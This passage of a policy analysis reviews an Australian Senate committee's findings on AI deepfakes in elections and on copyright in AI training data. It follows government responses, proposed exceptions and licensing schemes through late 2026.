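The Senate had extended the inquiry so that the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence could study the US election of 5 November 2024. In *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of its final report, the committee concluded that AI appeared to have had no significant impact on the campaign or its outcome. There were relatively few reports of deepfakes, and some of the most notable deceptions, such as fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats to polling places, did not involve AI-generated content. The committee still stood by all five recommendations and stressed that social media platforms should be accountable for what they publish. Its chair, Tony Sheldon, had made the same point publicly days after the election, as Muscat (2024) reported in *Parliamentary inquiry chair says digital platforms need to be accountable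 for disinformation*.

The committee had only three weeks between the election and its deadline, but other researchers reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told the British Parliament that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. It attributed this mainly to their low volume compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by influencers. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, agreed that the predicted catastrophe did not happen in the United States, but warned that limited data and poor disclosure in political advertising made firm conclusions difficult.

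These findings give little reason to credit the accord's signatories. Deepfakes may have been scarce because the companies blocked them, because campaigners found ordinary lies cheaper to produce, or because researchers failed to detect them. These sources contain no evidence that would distinguish between the three explanations.

### The 2025 election and the law since

The government proposed a law before the 2025 election, but Parliament did not pass it. According to the Australian Government's response to the committee, the Electoral Communications Bill of 2024 would have prohibited anyone from authorising inaccurate and misleading electoral material and required digitally modified material to carry a statement disclosing the modification. Either rule would have applied to the hospital video.

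In a separate response to an inquiry into the 2022 election, the government agreed that laws on truth in political advertising would strengthen elections. Pocock called it "the height of hypocrisy" to support the idea without advancing the legislation, according to AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned*.

Australia therefore went into the May 2025 election with sections 321D and 329 unchanged. The AEC expanded Stop and Consider, its campaign to teach voters to question what they read and see. Rogers had told the committee that an earlier round cost two cents per voter and that about 20 per cent of the community recognised it. Many of those people said it had changed how they judged online sources, though such self-reports are not always reliable.

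Afterwards the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, the group of government agencies that monitors threats to elections, assessed that AI had not interfered with the running of the election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. The assessment does not cover whether deepfakes misled voters about candidates, the harm that federal law does not address.

In its March 2026 response, the government did not say whether it accepted any of the five recommendations. On voluntary labelling, it pointed to a guide for businesses on being clear about AI-generated content. The guide came out in December 2025, seven months after the election for which the committee had wanted codes, so the voluntary approach had not delivered the speed that was meant to justify it. In Recommendation 3, the committee had asked for new laws to fit with three other reforms, and by then the government had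 enacted none of them. Without the guardrails, Recommendation 4 had nothing to apply to. The government put off any change to electoral law until Parliament's electoral matters committee had finished its inquiry into the 2025 election.

In March 2026, New South Wales became the second Australian jurisdiction to legislate on political deepfakes, according to the NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*. Its Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Act creates two offences, one of which is publishing or distributing a deepfake during an election period. As a state law, it does not govern federal elections.

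Federal law still had the same gap in October 2026, when a parliamentary committee questioned Jeff Pope, the current electoral commissioner. The independent MP Kate Chaney asked about deepfakes of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash or biting the head off a puppy. Pope replied that the AEC could not contain either, The Queenslander reported in *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026). He suggested a legal duty to label deepfakes and warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication.

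Browne's article suggests that parties are already using deepfakes while the law remains unsettled. Before Victoria's 2026 state election, the Liberals ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier napped during the workday, and Labor published one showing two rival leaders threatening to "Americanise" health care. Browne's think tank supports laws on truth in political advertising, so he had reason to choose striking cases, but they show that the major parties use the technology themselves.

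Pope may be able to introduce some labelling without Parliament. The Electoral Act lets the commissioner determine how authorisation statements must be set out, and in September 2026 the AEC listed the labelling of deepfakes among possible changes to those rules before the next federal election. Such a rule would presumably apply only to material that already needs an authorisation. The party in the example could still publish its hospital video with a label.

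## Copyright and the data used to train AI

DIGI does not appear to have taken a public position on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The committee cited nothing from Submission 155 on copyright, and McGrath and Reynolds quoted DIGI only on existing regulation. *Australian Government rules out text and data mining (TDM) exception*, a report in the arts magazine Limelight on a 2025 decision, lists the Tech Council of Australia, the Business Council of Australia and "several global tech companies" as having wanted such an exception. Some of those companies may well belong to DIGI, but their view is not necessarily DIGI's, because by 2026 its members also included Spotify, which depends on licensed music.

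### Copying a novel

Suppose a developer adds the e-book of a recent Australian novel to the text used to train a language model. Training software runs the text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. The finished model does not normally hold the novel as a file, but the developer has to copy the book to train on it.

Copying a work to train AI is very probably a reproduction that needs permission, because copyright gives the owner, usually the author or publisher, the exclusive right to reproduce it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that feeding works into a model involves reproducing and adapting them, which can infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or the law provides an exception. The Australian Copyright Council told the committee much the same. In August 2025 the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said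 there was no ambiguity about how copyright law applied to training, according to the Copyright Agency (2025), which licenses text and images for their owners.

Australia's main copyright exceptions are for "fair dealing" (the committee's final report mistakenly calls them "fair use"). They cover only particular purposes, such as research or study, criticism or review, and parody or satire. A developer might describe training as research, but the dealing must also be fair. The council thought Australian courts were unlikely to accept this argument where a developer copied works without payment to build a product that competes with them. Thomson Reuters' *Copyright and AI* also mentions sections 43A and 43B of the Copyright Act, which allow some temporary copies made while communicating a work or as part of a technical process. Australian courts have not applied these sections to AI, and they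 seem poorly suited to a novel that the developer keeps in a dataset.

The answer may change if the copying happens abroad, because the place where training occurs affects which country's copyright law applies. Much training occurs in the United States, according to Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course*. American law has a broad fair use defence that is not limited to listed purposes, and developers there can argue that it covers training. In 2024 the Copyright Agency counted more than 24 American copyright cases against AI developers. If the developer copied the novel in California, the owner would probably have to bring the claim under American law, however strict Australian law is.

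Australian law could still apply to what the model produces in Australia. The council said a user who prompted the model to reproduce a substantial part of the novel might be liable. The owner of the AI platform might also be liable if it could have prevented the infringement and failed to take reasonable steps to do so.

The committee concluded that unlicensed training was "likely to amount to a breach of copyright" under Australian law. This is a fair reading for training done in Australia. Australian law gives novelists much less protection when the training is done elsewhere, and it may well discourage developers from training in Australia.

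### The case for an exception

A text and data mining exception would let people copy works for computer analysis without the copyright owner's permission. A broad exception would let developers train AI on a novel, for example, without paying for it. No witness made the whole case for an exception, but companies and other groups supplied evidence for most of the premises of that case.

Google argued that developers need copyrighted work to build good models. Lucinda Longcroft, its director of government affairs for Australia and New Zealand, told the senators that copyright generally lasts for at least 70 years after an author's death. She said that if Google excluded works still under copyright, its models would lack data on modern events and on social issues such as LGBTQI rights, and would probably show bias. This is a plausible argument that developers need access to recent works, but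 it doesn't show that the access should be free. The Copyright Agency replied that developers could already use "a vast range of content" lawfully, including under licence.

AI developers may be unable to negotiate with millions of copyright owners. Meta told the committee that, at the scale of its training data, nobody could know for certain whether specific public material was under copyright. Collecting societies reduce this problem by licensing the works of many owners at once. The music rights society APRA AMCOS claimed in September 2026 that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Collecting societies have an interest in this solution because they would handle the fees. They could not license every photograph and blog post on the web, but the owners of published novels and recorded music are usually easy to find.

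The argument about international competition came partly from outside the technology industry. The Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group, which represents schools and public vocational colleges, said the lack of a fair use exception created "significant impediments" to developing and using AI in Australia. It wanted reform "to level the playing field". In an October submission on copyright, the AIIA (2024) also supported training AI on copyrighted material under fair use principles.

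The Copyright Agency answered that Britain had recently rejected a broader exception, that Japan was considering narrowing its own, and that developers in the United States faced many lawsuits. These examples show that other countries were also cautious, but not that Australia's rules were as permissive as theirs. The agency added in its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) that neither AI development nor data centres required an exception. The claim about data centres has good support, because the Australian Government reported that Australia attracted US$6.7 billion of investment in them in 2024, the second-highest total in the world. This is weaker evidence about training, because a data centre can run finished models without copying works to train new ones.

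Nicole Foster, a policy director at Amazon's cloud business, said the availability of content would be key to ensuring that AI represented "non-dominant cultures". Amazon declined to respond when asked whether its concern for Australian culture extended to paying Australian creators. Representing a culture without consent can also harm its people. The Australian Society of Authors warned that AI could produce fake Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and use stories without regard to cultural protocols. The National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Music Office feared that communities that live partly from their art would lose income, which would also affect their health.

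An exception would also be easier to justify if AI did not compete with the works it was trained on. Foster told the committee that developers could use "memory suppression" to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted content. Amazon protects its customers against some copyright claims, but not if they should have known their content might infringe. The committee took this exclusion as a sign that the safeguards were imperfect. Even perfect suppression would not stop a model from producing a cheap rival to a novel it was trained on. The Australian Society of Authors feared that large numbers of such books would make professional writers harder to find and push prices down.

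Many creators expected AI to harm their income. In surveys cited by the committee, 94 per cent of responding members of the Australian Writers' Guild thought AI would harm their livelihoods, and 82 per cent of music creators feared they might no longer make a living from their work. Some creators also expected benefits. Creative Australia, the government's arts body, found that 43 per cent of composers thought AI would increase their own opportunities to earn, compared with 29 per cent of writers.

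Performers also wanted control over their voices. Their union, the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), asked for consent, compensation and the ability to opt out, and wanted strict limits on any exceptions for text and data mining. A group of screen guilds went further, proposing that developers get permission before training and then pay royalties on outputs based on the work.

### What the companies disclosed

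Longcroft told the senators that Google trained its models on a "large corpus of publicly available data". The committee took this as a concession that the company used copyrighted work without permission or payment. Google declined to say whether it also trained on copyrighted content from YouTube and YouTube Music.

Amazon would not say whether it used copyrighted work without permission, replying that it did not disclose specific sources but respected "the rights of artists and creators". It also declined to say whether it trained AI on copyrighted content from Kindle and Audible, its e-book and audiobook services. The committee reported this alongside a former executive's allegation that Amazon had told staff to ignore copyright law. The allegation was made in a dispute and is not a finding.

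Meta said the scale of its training data made it "infeasible" to document and disclose individual items. The committee noted that Meta faced lawsuits in the United States over a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, including up to 18,000 Australian works. Meta's answer may be true of text gathered from across the web, but it is much less convincing for a collection of books, because a developer can list the titles.

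The committee condemned the large developers' "absolute lack of transparency". It said it was "farcical" for Google, Amazon and Meta to present their use of Australian work as a public good, and told them to start by licensing that work fairly. This was mainly an attack on the companies' motives, but they could profit from Australian content and still be right that models trained without it would represent Australia badly.

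The charge of hypocrisy had a stronger basis. When senators asked why Google would not be open about its training data, Tulsee Doshi, a product director for responsible AI, cited user privacy and the need to protect intellectual property and competitively sensitive information. The committee observed that Google was protecting its own intellectual property by hiding its use of other people's.

Public summaries of training datasets were an available compromise. MEAA asked for these rather than complete copies. The AIIA opposed "indiscriminate disclosure" because of trade secrets, but recommended the EU's AI Act as a model. That law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Whether a summary would help the novelist depends on whether it names individual books or only broad sources.

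### Recommendations 8 to 10

In Recommendation 8, the committee called on the government to keep consulting creators, through the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG), about solutions to the "unprecedented theft" of their work by multinational technology companies. The Attorney-General's Department had set up CAIRG in December 2023. The word "theft" is stronger than the committee's own legal analysis. Elsewhere the committee wrote that if the practice "is not already unlawful, then it should be", which left open the possibility that some of it was lawful.

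Recommendation 9 would have the government require AI developers to be transparent about the copyrighted works in their training data, and ensure that they license and pay for those works. A novelist could then find out that a developer had copied their book, and would receive a fee for it. The committee wanted this done "in line with existing copyright frameworks", but those frameworks may not cover copies made in California. Parliament could instead impose the duty on anyone who offers an AI product in Australia, but the recommendation does not include this.

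In Recommendation 10, the committee called for urgent consultation on a mechanism to pay creators for commercial AI outputs based on their work. If a studio used a model trained on a novel to write a film script, for example, the novelist might receive a share. It is hard to establish how much one novel among millions of documents contributed to the script, and the committee accepted that the best approach needed more investigation.

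McGrath and Reynolds explicitly supported only Recommendation 10. On Recommendation 8, they opposed any breach of the Copyright Act, intentional or not. On Recommendation 9, they called on developers to be "upfront" but did not endorse a legal duty to disclose. They also slightly overstated the evidence when they wrote that Meta, Amazon and Google had variously failed to answer, said that models were impossible to develop without copyrighted work, or said that they could not know what they had used. The final report attributes the claim of impossibility to OpenAI. Google had argued only that its models would be worse without it.

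The Copyright Agency (2024) welcomed the final report the day after its release.

### From an exception to paid licences

The proposal for an exception returned in August 2025, when the Productivity Commission published an interim report on data and digital technology. Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* describes an amendment that would have added a fair dealing exception for text and data mining, including AI training. Developers would presumably still have had to show that the copying was fair, so the exception was narrower than an unconditional right to copy. According to the Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025), the commission asked for views on whether Australia needed an exception and on what conditions. It had not yet recommended the change, despite the title of the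 Wolters Kluwer article.

The Australian Society of Authors (2025) objected that the commission had not analysed the productivity of the copyright industries. This was a reasonable criticism of a report about productivity, since a copyright exception that helped AI developers could reduce output elsewhere.

On 26 October 2025, before the Productivity Commission published its final report, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception. The Attorney-General's Department said the exception would have let developers use Australian creators' work "for free and without permission". The commission then retreated in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), published that December. It thought changing copyright law would be "premature" and advised the government to monitor the issue for three years, according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for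 humans. AI has changed the context*.

In its March 2026 response to the Senate committee, the government answered Recommendations 8 to 10 together and again did not say whether it accepted them. It was in effect carrying out Recommendation 8, because it had consulted CAIRG on licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material and a cheaper way to pursue small claims. It made no commitment on payment for AI outputs or on the disclosure of training data, without which a novelist may never learn that their work was copied.

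Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made a stronger promise in July 2026, saying that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). He said that this included control over the price, and that anything less was theft.

Two months later, *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government was considering ways to allow training on local content. In a letter to Albanese, the News Media Alliance (2026) and other copyright groups described a "safe harbor" that would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. In another letter, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) listed statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas among the options.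 It noted on 2 November that the government had released no legislative text, so the details could differ from the usual forms of these schemes.

| Scheme | Could the developer copy the novel without asking? | What the owner would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | No | An agreed fee, if the two sides reach a deal |
| Text and data mining exception | Yes | Nothing |
| Statutory licence | Yes | A payment under rules set by law |
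| Extended collective licence | Yes, unless the owner opts out | A share of the fees that a collecting society negotiates |
| Safe harbour | Yes, once the developer meets the conditions | Perhaps a share of the fund, or nothing if the developer made its deals with other owners |

The News Media Alliance and its co-signatories called the proposals a broad exception "in all but name". That is an exaggeration where copyright owners would be paid, but the signatories were right that owners would lose control. A novelist who cannot refuse to let a work be used has little power over the price, so a statutory licence would be hard to reconcile with what Albanese had promised.

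Parliament set up a new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Its final report in November backed a new way to compensate artists for AI training. The Coalition supported this and the music industry opposed it, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). Yet in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Welcoming this finding is compatible with opposing the compensation plan, because a musician can agree with the principle and still distrust any scheme that replaces direct licensing.

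The courts may take up the question before Parliament does. In December, Bansal (2026) reported in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that a major law firm was exploring a class action. Such a case would probably have to establish where the copying took place. It might also force a developer to disclose what it had copied, which the senators had been unable to do.
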